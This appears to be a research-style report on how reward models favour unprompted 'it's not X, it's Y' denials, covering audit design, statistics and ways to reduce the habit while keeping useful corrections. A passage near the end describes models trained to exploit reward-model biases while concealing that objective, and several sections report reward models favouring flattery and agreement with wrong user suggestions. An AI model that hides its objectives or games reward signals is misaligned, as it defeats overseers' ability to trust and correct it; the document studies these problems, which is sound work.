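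The reward models' insensitivity to context could mean that human raters like how the contrast sounds, or that the models have overgeneralized from people's liking for useful corrections. To find out which, researchers would need to show people the same edited answers. If people preferred answers with the needed denials but not those with unprompted ones, the reward models would be mispredicting human preferences. If people liked both kinds of denial, collecting more of the same ratings would not discourage unprompted rebuttals.

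## How to audit a reward model for this preference

The two published tests of reward models are incomplete. Zamaraeva and colleagues controlled for the length of the clause they removed but didn't record whether the context called for it. Peng and colleagues recorded the context but had no neutral clause for comparison. A full audit would control for length, record the context, and add a test that neither group ran, in which the answer stays the same and only the user's message changes. Auditors could then tell whether a reward model favors answers with a contrast, and whether it favors them more when the user holds the rejected view.

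### Collecting and labeling answers

Auditors should start with real assistant answers, since those are what a reward model scores during training. The prompts should include personal conversations as well as essays and exercises, because reassurances such as "You're not lazy" are rare in answers to benchmark questions.

Software can find candidates, but people need to check them. Peng and colleagues' program, which capped X at 160 characters and Y at 220, could miss some uses and match some questions by mistake. An English search would have to cover every form of the contrast. Taking only one contrast from each prompt simplifies the statistics by keeping the cases independent.

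Annotators then read the prompt and the whole answer and decide whether the context justifies the denial. Peng and colleagues hid the rewards, the edited versions and the source of the answer from them, since any of these could sway their judgment. At least two people should label each case independently. Auditors should exclude defective uses, because a false sentence deserves a lower reward whatever its form. Peng and colleagues excluded these and the two cases with no real contrast, which left 301 of their 307 cases.

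### Writing and checking the variants

Suppose a user asks an assistant about stale bread. Bread goes stale mainly because its starch hardens, which can happen even if the loaf loses no water. The auditors write three versions of the assistant's sentence explaining this and keep the rest of the answer the same, including its advice to warm the loaf in the oven.

| Version | Example | What comparing it with the original tests |
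|---|---|---|
| Original | "Staling isn't mainly bread drying out, it's starch hardening." | |
| Reordered | "Staling is mainly starch hardening, not bread drying out." | Whether the denial should come first |
| Y alone | "Staling is mainly starch hardening." | Whether the denial should be there at all |
| Y with a neutral clause | "Staling is mainly starch hardening within days of baking." | Whether the denial earns more than other words of the same length |

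If the original outscores Y alone but not the neutral version, the reward model may simply give longer sentences higher scores. If it outscores the neutral version but not the reordered one, the reward model gives the denial a higher score wherever it appears. Peng and colleagues also prepared a version that split the contrast over two sentences, but they didn't report its results. That version would be worth testing in English, because chatbots often write "It's not X. It's Y."

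Before anyone scores the variants, a reader who doesn't know which one is the original should check that Y means the same in all of them, that the neutral clause is true, and that the next sentence still follows. Peng and colleagues repaired some variants after scoring and had to leave them out of their quality-matched comparison, because the quality scores referred to the old wording.

Auditors should also make some trivial edits, such as replacing a word elsewhere in the answer with a synonym. If these edits change the reward as much as removing the denial does, the effect of the denial is too small to interpret.

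### Scoring the versions

Each reward model should receive the user's message and the complete answer, without labels. An LLM judge should receive each pair of answers in both orders.

The audit should cover reward models built on different language models and trained on different data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the values a reward model favors depend partly on the language model it is built on. This effect persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. A result from one model family therefore may not hold for another.

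Some reward models can't process long answers. In Peng and colleagues' test, three of the five models scored every version of only 252 answers, while the other two did so for 305. To compare reward models fairly, auditors should use only the answers that all of them could score.

### Changing only the user's message

Comparing needed denials with unlicensed ones means comparing different answers. The needed ones might be about different subjects or come earlier in the text, and a reward model could be responding to that. To rule this out, auditors can keep the answer fixed and write two versions of the user's message:

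- X stated: "My bread goes stale in two days because it's drying out. What can I do?"
- X not stated: "My bread goes stale in two days. What can I do?"

The reward model scores the answer with the contrast and the answer with Y alone as replies to each message. Here $r(m, a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ to message $m$. The two messages are $m_1$, which states X, and $m_0$, which doesn't. The two answers are $a_c$, with the contrast, and $a_p$, without it. The measure is the advantage of the contrast when the user stated X, minus its advantage when they didn't:

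$$S = [r(m_1, a_c) - r(m_1, a_p)] - [r(m_0, a_c) - r(m_0, a_p)]$$

Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same message, so a message can shift the scores of all its answers by an arbitrary amount. That shift cancels out in S, because S includes both answers' scores under each message. It wouldn't cancel if auditors compared only the scores of the answer with the contrast under the two messages.

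With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| User's message | With the contrast | Y alone | Advantage of the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| X stated | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| X not stated | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

So $S = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the contrast would win 69% of the time when the user blamed drying and 57% of the time when they didn't. This invented reward model favors the contrast more when the user blamed drying, but it still rewards the unprompted denial.

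Auditors should therefore report both advantages along with S. A reward model with advantages of 0.3 and 0.3 has an S of 0 and favors the contrast whatever the user says. One with advantages of 0.8 and −0.4 has an S of 1.2. Only this last model would train an assistant to correct the user who blames drying and give the other user a plain answer.

Keeping the answers the same for both messages also makes S less vulnerable to bad editing. If a clumsy phrase lowers the plain version's score by 0.2, both advantages are too high by 0.2, but S doesn't change. This works only if the phrase lowers the score by the same amount under both messages.

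#### What else could change the score

A reward model could respond to the user's statement by favoring answers that agree with it, which is unrelated to misattribution. *One Bias After Another* tested for this with a similar change to the user's message, adding a suggested answer to questions that each reward model could already answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. Such a model might mark down "isn't mainly bread drying out" because the user has just said that the bread is drying out. S would then be low or negative even if the model detected that the user needed correcting. To check for this, auditors can add an answer that endorses X ("Staling is mainly bread drying out") and see whether its reward rises relative to Y alone when the user states X.

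Another bias could make S too high. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found signs that one reward model favors "contextual mirroring", in which an answer repeats details from the user's message. When a user mentions drying, an answer that denies drying repeats their words, and a reward model could score it higher for that reason, regardless of who believes what. A third message can test for this: "My bread goes stale in two days. My neighbor says it's drying out, but I disagree. What can I do?" If the contrast gains as much here as it does when the user blames drying, the reward model is responding to the mention of drying and not to the user's belief.

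The third message is also relevant to the dispute about what denials presuppose. On the weak view, the neighbor's theory is enough to make drying a live alternative, while the blunt version of the strong view requires the user to believe the theory. A fourth message with a detail of similar length, such as "I buy it sliced", would show whether even irrelevant information changes the result.

In the bread example, drying out is an obvious guess even if the user doesn't mention it, so an annotator could reasonably decide that the denial is justified even in reply to the plain message. The audit should therefore include many cases in which nothing in the plain message suggests X, such as the basil example, where the plant leans toward the window but shows no sign of thirst.

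### Turning scores into results

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the original scores higher than a variant. Peng and colleagues leave out ties, so for W wins and L losses the rate is:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W}{W + L}$$

The reward models OffsetBias and Skywork both had a win rate of 73% for the original over the reordered version, but 9% of OffsetBias's pairs were ties, compared with 39% of Skywork's. Exact ties between different texts probably often come from rounding, so auditors should compute rewards at high precision and report the number of ties alongside the win rate.

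A win rate also ignores the size of each win. Averaging the differences in reward keeps that information, but reward models use different scales, and a difference of 1 may be large for one and small for another. Peng and colleagues therefore divide each difference by $s$, the standard deviation of that model's rewards for the original answers:

$$d = \frac{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{variant}}}{s}$$

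A $d$ of 0.1 means that the original's reward is higher by a tenth of the typical spread in rewards, but that spread depends on which answers are in the audit. If auditors add some terrible answers, $s$ grows and every $d$ shrinks, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Standardized differences are therefore suitable for comparing models within one audit but not across audits that used different answers. It helps to report the raw differences too, since the Bradley-Terry model converts them directly into probabilities.

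Functional sensitivity is the average advantage of the original for needed denials minus its average advantage for unlicensed ones:

$$FS = \bar{d}_{\text{needed}} - \bar{d}_{\text{unlicensed}}$$

For LLM judges, Peng and colleagues use average preference scores in place of $d$. FS and S both measure whether context changes the preference. An audit should report both, because FS uses denials as they occur in real conversations, while S compares each answer with itself and so gives better evidence that the context caused the difference.

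#### Bootstrap intervals

Another set of answers would have produced somewhat different averages. A bootstrap estimates how different without collecting more answers. If the audit has 200 answers, software draws 200 at random from that set, with some drawn more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. It repeats this many times (Peng and colleagues used 10,000) and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

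The software should draw whole answers, each with all its variants and messages. The scores for one answer tend to rise and fall together, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. If several answers come from the same prompt, it should draw whole prompts instead.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that context has no effect, so auditors should decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Even a small S could matter. Under the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, ideal training multiplies the odds of the denial by a factor that is $e^{S/\beta}$ times as large for users who state X as for those who don't. If β is 0.1, an S of only 0.1 makes the factor 2.7 times as large.

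### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a reward model truly prefers the contrast in 60% of untied pairs. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a preference, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 50%. In the standard formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

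Auditors therefore need 194 untied pairs, or about 317 pairs in all if ties are as common as they were for Skywork in the example above.

Comparing two groups takes more pairs than testing one, because chance affects both win rates. Auditors need about 387 untied pairs in each group to distinguish a 60% win rate for needed denials from a 50% win rate for unlicensed denials.

The published samples are mostly smaller. For each one, the table gives the smallest difference in win rates that the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting. Only the first row accounts for ties.

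| Comparison | Sample | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues: original and variant, matched for quality | 41 to 57 untied pairs | 68–71% against 50% |
| Peng and colleagues: needed and unlicensed denials | 141 and 74 answers | About 20 percentage points |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues: original and neutral clause | 424 sentences | 57% against 50% |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues: annoying and legitimate uses, first researcher | 40 and 261 sentences | About 23 percentage points |
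| Zamaraeva and colleagues: the same, second researcher | 26 and 264 sentences | About 28 percentage points |

Only the comparison with the neutral clause has enough cases to detect a 60% win rate reliably. Both research groups also analyzed the sizes of the differences, which usually takes fewer cases than counting wins. Even so, finding no effect of context in samples like these is weak evidence that none exists.

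Scoring the same answers with and without X in the user's message requires far fewer answers than scoring two separate groups, because each answer serves as its own comparison. Suppose the reward model scores the contrast higher for 50% of answers when the user hasn't stated X and 60% when they have. If stating X changes the result in favor of the contrast for 15% of answers and against it for 5%, about 155 answers are enough to detect the difference. Two separate groups would need about 774 answers in total.

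### When an edit changes more than the contrast

A large audit would probably rely on a language model to write the variants, and a model asked to remove a denial may also fix a typo or smooth an awkward sentence. The reward model then compares a polished variant with an unpolished original. Testing more answers won't remove this bias if the language model makes the same kind of improvement every time.

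*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposed a solution that researchers still use, in which a language model rewrites the answer twice. To measure the effect of a contrast, the language model first removes it and then puts it back. Auditors compare the reward model's scores for the two rewrites and ignore its score for the original. Rewriting also fixes typos, so comparing two rewrites keeps those fixes from affecting the result.

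Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives a typo −0.4 and a contrast +0.3.

| Version | Contrast | Typo | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 2.0 |
| Rewritten once | No | No | 2.1 |
| Rewritten twice | Yes | No | 2.4 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1, which wrongly suggests that the contrast lowers the reward model's score. Comparing the two rewrites gives 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, which correctly shows that the contrast raises it.

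The problem also appears in real data. Reber and colleagues had a model reverse the sentiment of a set of answers and then reverse it back. ArmoRM's rewards for the resulting answers differed from those for the originals, so the edits had changed something besides sentiment.

The method can also start with an answer that has no contrast, add one, and then remove it. This estimates how much reward an assistant would gain by adding a denial to a plain answer, which is the more relevant figure for unprompted rebuttals. Reber and colleagues warn that the two starting points can give substantially different results.

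Reber and colleagues prove that averages from double rewriting are correct under two assumptions. First, the editor's side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit. Second, the reward must be a simple sum, in which a fixed typo is worth the same with or without the contrast. They don't claim that these assumptions always hold.

The first assumption is doubtful for contrasts. An editor can remove a denial by deleting words, but to add one it has to choose something to deny. A model that restores the denial about bread might write "not the flour going bad", which is a different and perhaps less plausible claim. Auditors can reduce this problem by supplying the original X and Y. When people can make the edit cleanly by deleting a few words, a second rewrite may add more noise than it removes. A sensible compromise is to use careful minimal edits for the main audit and double rewriting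 on a subset, to see whether the results agree.

### General tools for finding biases

Some tools test for a bias the auditor already suspects, and others search for biases nobody has named. Either kind could miss a preference for unprompted rebuttals if it averages results across conversations where the user needs correcting and ones where they don't.

#### Testing a suspected bias

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The researchers collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models preferred the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

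The study reports two measures. The skew rate is how often a reward model prefers the version with the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often its choice differs from the human majority on the same pair. Only the miscalibration rate could reveal that a model prefers the feature in the wrong contexts. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the user stated X in half of them. People prefer the contrast in those 50 pairs and the plain answer in the rest. A reward model with exactly the opposite preferences would have the same 50% skew rate as people, but a 100% miscalibration rate. One that always prefers the contrast would have a 100% skew rate and a 50% miscalibration rate.

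This method could detect a context-dependent bias, as long as auditors test both kinds of message and report the results separately. Collecting human choices is expensive, but without them auditors can't tell whether a reward model has learned people's preferences accurately.

*One Bias After Another* tests a reward model's behavior and also examines its internal activity. To locate a bias, the researchers average this activity separately for answers with and without a feature, and treat the difference as the direction that represents the feature. They then remove that direction and check whether the bias shrinks. This worked for biases concerning length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. It didn't work well for siding with the user, because removing the direction reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

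An unprompted rebuttal is probably one of the harder cases to audit, because whether a denial was needed depends on how the answer relates to the user's message. A single direction in the reward model's activations might represent only "this answer contains a denial". Comparing the model's scores across messages could reveal the bias even if no single direction represents an unneeded denial.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for tracing where a reward comes from. In many reward models, the final score is a weighted sum of the model's last internal state, so the software can divide the score exactly among the parts of the model that contributed to that state. It can also replace one part's activity with its activity on another answer and measure how much the reward changes.

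Nadaf tried both approaches on two reward models and found that the parts that contributed most to the score weren't the ones whose replacement changed it most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A large contribution to the score is therefore not enough to show that a part causes the preference for denials.

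The software also includes ready-made tests for length, confidence, formatting, flattery and repetition. None of them covers corrective framing, but Nadaf recommends that users supply their own pairs, which could include the bread answers under both messages. The auditor would still have to think of the test and would need the reward model's weights to run the software.

#### Searching for unknown biases

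He and colleagues trained a model to read two answers and propose what made one score higher than the other. To check a proposal, an editor adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. A proposal must pass both checks. This guards against an editor that improves every answer it edits, because its removals would raise the reward too. Between 38% and 48% of the trained models' proposals passed both checks, so even a plausible explanation is more likely to fail than pass.

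He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers to identify six potential biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including contextual mirroring, padding, prestigious language and assertive wording. Corrective framing isn't among the six, but they could easily have missed it with so few answers. If unlicensed denials are about as common as Peng and colleagues' figures suggest for Mandarin, 100 answers would contain only about three to eight.

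The proposing model sees the user's message, so it could in principle suggest "corrects a belief the user never expressed". But He and colleagues then group similar proposals into general tendencies, which could remove the condition that the user never expressed the belief. The search would be more likely to find this preference if auditors supplied many contrasting pairs, some under messages that state the belief and some under messages that don't.

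Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model often favors answers with redundant spacing or invented content. An auditor can spot redundant spacing from the answer alone, but has to check invented content against other information and unprompted rebuttals against the user's message. Auditors could start this method with a hypothesis about such rebuttals, but they should test the refined hypotheses on new answers.

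### What an audit can't settle

Annotators disagree about which denials the context justifies. Auditors could keep only the cases on which two annotators agree, but at the 66% agreement in Peng and colleagues' study, they would have to label about 294 cases to keep 194. The kept cases would also be the clearest, so the results might not apply to borderline ones. Auditors can reduce the problem by changing the user's message, because they then decide what the user says, but annotators still have to judge whether the plain message suggests X.

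Outsiders also can't audit the most important reward models, because the companies behind the leading assistants don't let them score text with the reward models used in training. The public reward models in the two studies of contrasts all have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can audit a commercial LLM judge by sending it pairs of answers, but they seldom know whether a company used that judge in training, or what criteria it gave the judge.

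With open models, auditors can get around this by calculating DPO's implicit reward from an answer's probability before and after training. The checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 would let them do this for each version of an answer under each message, without a separate reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* derives usable implicit rewards from log probabilities in a similar way. To audit a commercial assistant, outsiders would need an answer's probability under the models from before and after training, and companies rarely release the earlier model.

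Auditors who can see only an assistant's outputs can send it both messages about bread many times and count how often it denies that drying is the cause. Comparing the counts shows whether the assistant takes account of what the user said, but not what its reward model favored. If 31% of answers to the plain message contain the denial, for example, training might have raised the rate from 5%, or it might already have been 31% before training.

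Experiments with deliberately biased models show how hard it is to infer what an assistant was rewarded for by studying the assistant. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit reward models' biases while concealing that objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) reports that such exercises involved 52 biases and that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

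Kocher and colleagues' method compares the scores a model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, before and after training, so it needs scores from both versions of the model. On a model with deliberately added biases, it found words related to about a third of those biases. The method might reveal whether training had made "not" or "isn't" more likely, but a list of words wouldn't show whether the model had learned to correct mistaken users or to rebut views that nobody held.

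## How to reduce it and keep useful corrections

Several methods make models write fewer contrasts, but people disagree about the goal. Some want to remove the form. Oremus reports that one Reddit user suggested pasting Claude's output into a second chatbot and telling it to edit the text with a strict ban on "it wasn't X, it was Y". Boggia would have models use the form as often as people do in each genre. Peng and colleagues' six checks imply a third goal, keeping a denial where the context calls for it and cutting it elsewhere.

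Suppose a user writes, "I've had a cold since Monday. Should I take my leftover antibiotics twice a day or three times?" The question assumes that antibiotics treat colds. A good answer would say something like "Colds come from viruses, not bacteria, so antibiotics won't help." Under a blanket ban on denials, an assistant might write, "Colds come from viruses and usually clear up with rest and fluids." That is true, but the user could read it and take the antibiotics anyway. A careful writer could make the correction without a denial ("Antibiotics only kill bacteria, and a virus causes colds"), but a model that has learned to avoid denials may leave it out.

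Boggia measures progress toward the human rate with an index for each genre $g$:

$$\mathrm{EI}_g = \frac{D_g}{H_g}$$

Here $D_g$ is the number of contrasts per 10,000 words in the model's writing and $H_g$ is the number in people's writing. An index of 1 means that the two rates match. Aiming for 1 keeps a developer from cutting too many contrasts, which matters because Claude already seems to use them less than people do in informal answers. But an assistant could score 1 and still put every denial in the wrong place. People's habits are also an imperfect standard, since a third of the human uses that Peng and colleagues examined were unlicensed or redundant. And the right rate depends on the questions asked, since an assistant that answers many questions like the one about antibiotics needs more denials than one that mostly fixes spreadsheets.

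### Instructions, selection and rewriting

The easiest method is to tell the model to stop. Boggia had three sizes of Claude write 72 Italian texts, half from a neutral prompt and half from the same prompt with an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid forms such as "Non è X. È Y" ("It's not X. It's Y"). The table shows contrasts per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the instruction | People |
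|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | About 14 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | About 12 |
| Promotional writing | 32.3 | 16.8 | Not measured |

The instruction cut the rate by 72% in speeches, 70% in argument and 48% in promotional writing, although the last drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The human rates are rough, because the one for argument comes from a single author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria.

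Boggia concludes that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, but that rate is an average of two models that fell below it and one that stayed above it. The two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, stopped using the counted forms entirely, while the smallest, Haiku, only halved its rate. If all three wrote about the same amount, Haiku still produced around 33 contrasts per 10,000 words in speeches and 52 in argument.

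Two other methods also work without training. In one, the model writes six drafts and software keeps the draft with the fewest contrasts. This cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9. In the other, the model rewrites its draft in affirmative language, and this cut the rate to zero. Both require extra computation, and Boggia tried them on only two prompts per genre.

Choosing the draft with the fewest contrasts can leave out one the user needs. Suppose 80% of drafts answering the question about antibiotics include the contrast with bacteria, and none include any other contrast. There is about a 74% chance ($1 - 0.8^6$) that at least one of six drafts omits it, in which case the software would choose a draft without it.

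### An adapter with adjustable strength

Boggia also trained a model to write plainly, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, or weights. LoRA leaves a table $W$ as it is and learns a small correction, the product of two thin tables $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With an inner dimension of 32, $B$ and $A$ together contain 256,000. This pair, called an adapter, takes little compute to train, and a developer can remove it at any time. The scaling coefficient α sets its strength. At 0 the model writes as it did before, at 1 the adapter has its full effect, and values in between apply part of the correction.

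The first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain texts. The model learned to distinguish the plain text from the emphatic one in the training pairs, but contrasts in the new Italian texts it wrote rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, so the model can improve on the training pairs without becoming more likely to write plainly.

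The second attempt used supervised fine-tuning on only the plain texts from a larger set of 797 pairs. This adapter lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, from 75.4 to 1.7. The comparison doesn't show that DPO is generally unsuitable, because the second adapter also had more examples and twice the inner dimension.

In a further test, Boggia varied the strength of the successful adapter.

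| α | Speeches | Promotional writing | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

At 0.75, the rate of contrasts in argument is almost exactly the human rate of 12, but speeches have none. Boggia estimates the right setting for speeches is about 0.4. Promotional writing got worse at 0.25 before it got better. Each figure comes from 12 texts, so some of the unevenness may be chance, but a developer would probably need a separate setting for each genre.

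Even the right setting for a genre would make the assistant equally reluctant to deny things with every user, whether they want to take antibiotics for a cold or have just asked how long colds last. Boggia recommends checking whether an adapter preserves the meaning of answers and whether people find the result appropriate, but has so far only inspected the outputs informally.

### Steering the model as it writes

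Software can also intervene while the model is choosing its next word, most crudely by lowering the probability of words that often begin a contrast, such as "rather". Boggia calls this brittle because a model can easily make the same contrast in other words. Lowering the probability of "not" would also make it harder for the model to write "Do not take antibiotics for a cold."

A more flexible method, FUDGE, multiplies the probability of each possible next word by a classifier's estimate of how likely the finished text is to have a desired property. Suppose that after "Morning running is", a model gives "not" a probability of 30% and "about" 70%. The classifier estimates a 10% chance that the sentence will be free of contrasts after "not" and a 90% chance after "about". The products are 0.03 and 0.63, so when they are rescaled to sum to 100%, the probability of "not" falls to about 5%. The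 classifier would need the user's message as input to identify when a denial is useful, but the one Boggia proposes would measure only how strongly a text uses such contrasts.

A sampler can also wait until a whole unwanted phrase appears, then go back to the phrase's first word and choose a different one. *Antislop* (Paech and colleagues, 2025) does this for overused phrases in general, and also trains models to choose a different word where each phrase would begin. The sampler acts only on complete phrases, so it can leave "Do not take" alone, but a list of banned phrases still applies to every user.

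Another option is to change the model's internal activity. Researchers would average the difference in activity between emphatic and plain versions of the same texts, then subtract that average as the model writes. Boggia describes this method and FUDGE but tested neither on contrasts, and warns that the subtracted pattern may also support behavior people want.

### Repairing the reward model

If a reward model favors unprompted denials, an assistant trained on its scores may learn the habit again, even if its training examples contain none. Developers can retrain the reward model or edit it directly. The studies of these repairs targeted other biases, so they suggest that the repairs might work for denials but don't show that they do.

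*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests a fix that uses pairs of answers in which neither has the unwanted feature. A language model adds the feature to the worse answer, and the reward model trains on the new pair, so it learns that the feature doesn't make an answer better. After this training, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

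The repair worked best for vagueness and jargon. For flattery and list formatting, the reward models disagreed with people slightly more often than before. They had already favored flattery less than people did, so training them against it moved them further from people's preferences. Training against denials could overcorrect in the same way. If developers add denials only to the worse answers, the reward model will learn to penalize all denials, including the one about antibiotics. To teach the distinction, developers would also need pairs in which the user holds the mistaken belief and the better answer corrects it.

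He and colleagues used a similar repair on the biases they had discovered. As a control, they trained a second copy of each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a good answer to one with a deliberate flaw, such as unsupported authority or missing caveats.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
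|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. A developer who repaired a reward model without this control could easily overestimate the effect of the targeted pairs. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, the targeted repair raised FsfairX's score by 1.7 points and lowered the other two models' scores by 1.3 and 0.4 points.

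Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, repair a reward model without training it. The reward models they study calculate the reward as a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's internal state after reading an answer and $w$ is a list of weights called the reward head. The researchers collect pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers a flawed answer, and average the difference in $h$ between the flawed and the good answers. This gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. For a single direction, the edit is:

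$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot v)\,v$$

At α = 1, the reward no longer depends on $v$. Above 1, the reward model penalizes whatever $v$ represents. Liu and colleagues removed several directions at once and chose α separately for each of eight reward models. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often on average. This was 13.7 points better than the stronger of two retraining attempts.

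The edit also lowered some scores. Liu and colleagues write that all eight models improved on flaws they didn't target, but their table shows that three of them lost 0.4 to 1.9 points. On a separate benchmark, one model lost 7 points in coding and another lost 7 in mathematics. Larger values of α eventually made the reward models worse.

All eight chosen values were above 1, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. If a developer used such a value and $v$ represented denials in general, the reward model would switch from rewarding every denial to penalizing every one. The developer would need a direction that represents only *unneeded* denials, and a reward model may not have one.

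None of these three studies trained an assistant with a repaired reward model, so it is also unclear how much a repair would change what users read.

### Whether the habit moves into another form

A model that stops writing "rather than" might use another contrast instead. Zamaraeva and colleagues predict this because there are several ways to name a claim and reject it. Their evidence includes GPT-6-sol's revisions of its own papers, in which "rather than" became less common and trailing denials became more common.

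However, nobody had asked GPT-6-sol to avoid "rather than". It was told to respond to a review of the paper's methods, and the reviewer was told to ignore wording. The result shows that revision can shift the balance between forms, but it is weak evidence of what a model does when a developer suppresses one of them.

Zamaraeva and colleagues matched each sentence containing "rather than" with its closest counterpart in the Claude models' revisions. The three models removed the phrase from 158 sentences and replaced it with another contrast in only 29 (18%). Yet the papers Sonnet and Opus revised had more trailing denials than before, mostly in sentences the models had added. A model can therefore edit individual sentences well and still add contrasts to the paper overall.

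Boggia's experiments couldn't have detected such a shift because the Italian software counted only two of the three forms that the instruction named, plus a few similar ones. It left out the third, corrections with "anzi" ("or rather"), as well as trailing denials and the Italian for "rather than". Anyone testing a ban should count every form in whole answers, including reassurances and announced misconceptions, which may contain no contrast.

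Human revision doesn't reliably remove the habit either. Among 793 research papers with more than one version online, the average rate of "rather than" rose from 0.92 per 1,000 words in the first version to 0.99 in the latest. But authors can cut it when they look for it. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their paper with Claude and report deleting ten uses of "rather than" that it had introduced.

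### What developers have said

Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behavior at OpenAI, told Oremus that ChatGPT uses "contrastive phrasing" too often, which can feel formulaic, and that the company is working on ways to vary the chatbot's phrasing. Until then, she suggested, users can write custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to all of their conversations. Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Oremus's requests for an interview.

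OpenAI had already tried to make ChatGPT less presumptuous with GPT-5.3 Instant, whose release SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on March 3. OpenAI said the new version would cut back on "overly declarative phrasing" and "overly defensive or moralizing preambles" in response to user feedback. According to Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken*, some users reportedly canceled their subscriptions because ChatGPT kept making assumptions about their state of mind.

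The release addressed reassurances and lectures more directly than contrasts such as "it's not X, it's Y." Four months later, Oremus wrote that this phrasing showed no sign of fading. In its announcement, OpenAI gave examples of better answers but didn't explain how it changed the model or report how often the new version still makes unwarranted assumptions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model learned to recognize when reassurance is welcome or just to offer less of it.

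### Testing whether useful corrections survive

None of the experiments described here tested whether an assistant stops rebutting positions users never held while still correcting the ones they do hold. Boggia's count falls by the same amount whether a model drops a useful denial or a useless one.

Such a count can be misleading. Suppose one user in ten states a mistaken belief, and a developer compares two ways of reducing denials.

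| Version of the assistant | Denials when the user states the belief | Denials when they don't | Denials overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| Blanket ban | 8% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Ban with an exception for mistaken users | 78% | 3% | 10.5% |

The blanket ban and the ban with an exception are equally good at preventing unprompted rebuttals, but the blanket ban leaves most of the mistaken users uncorrected. A developer who looked only at total denials would still choose the blanket ban, because it cuts them by 90% and the ban with an exception cuts them by only 70%.

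The exception could start as an instruction, such as "Deny a claim only if I've made it or something I wrote suggests that I believe it. Otherwise, start with the answer." It might work better as a separate check on a finished draft, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 made this distinction when told to check the context but not when choosing the better answer. Developers could test it with paired messages like those in the audit and report denial rates separately for users who state the belief and users who don't.
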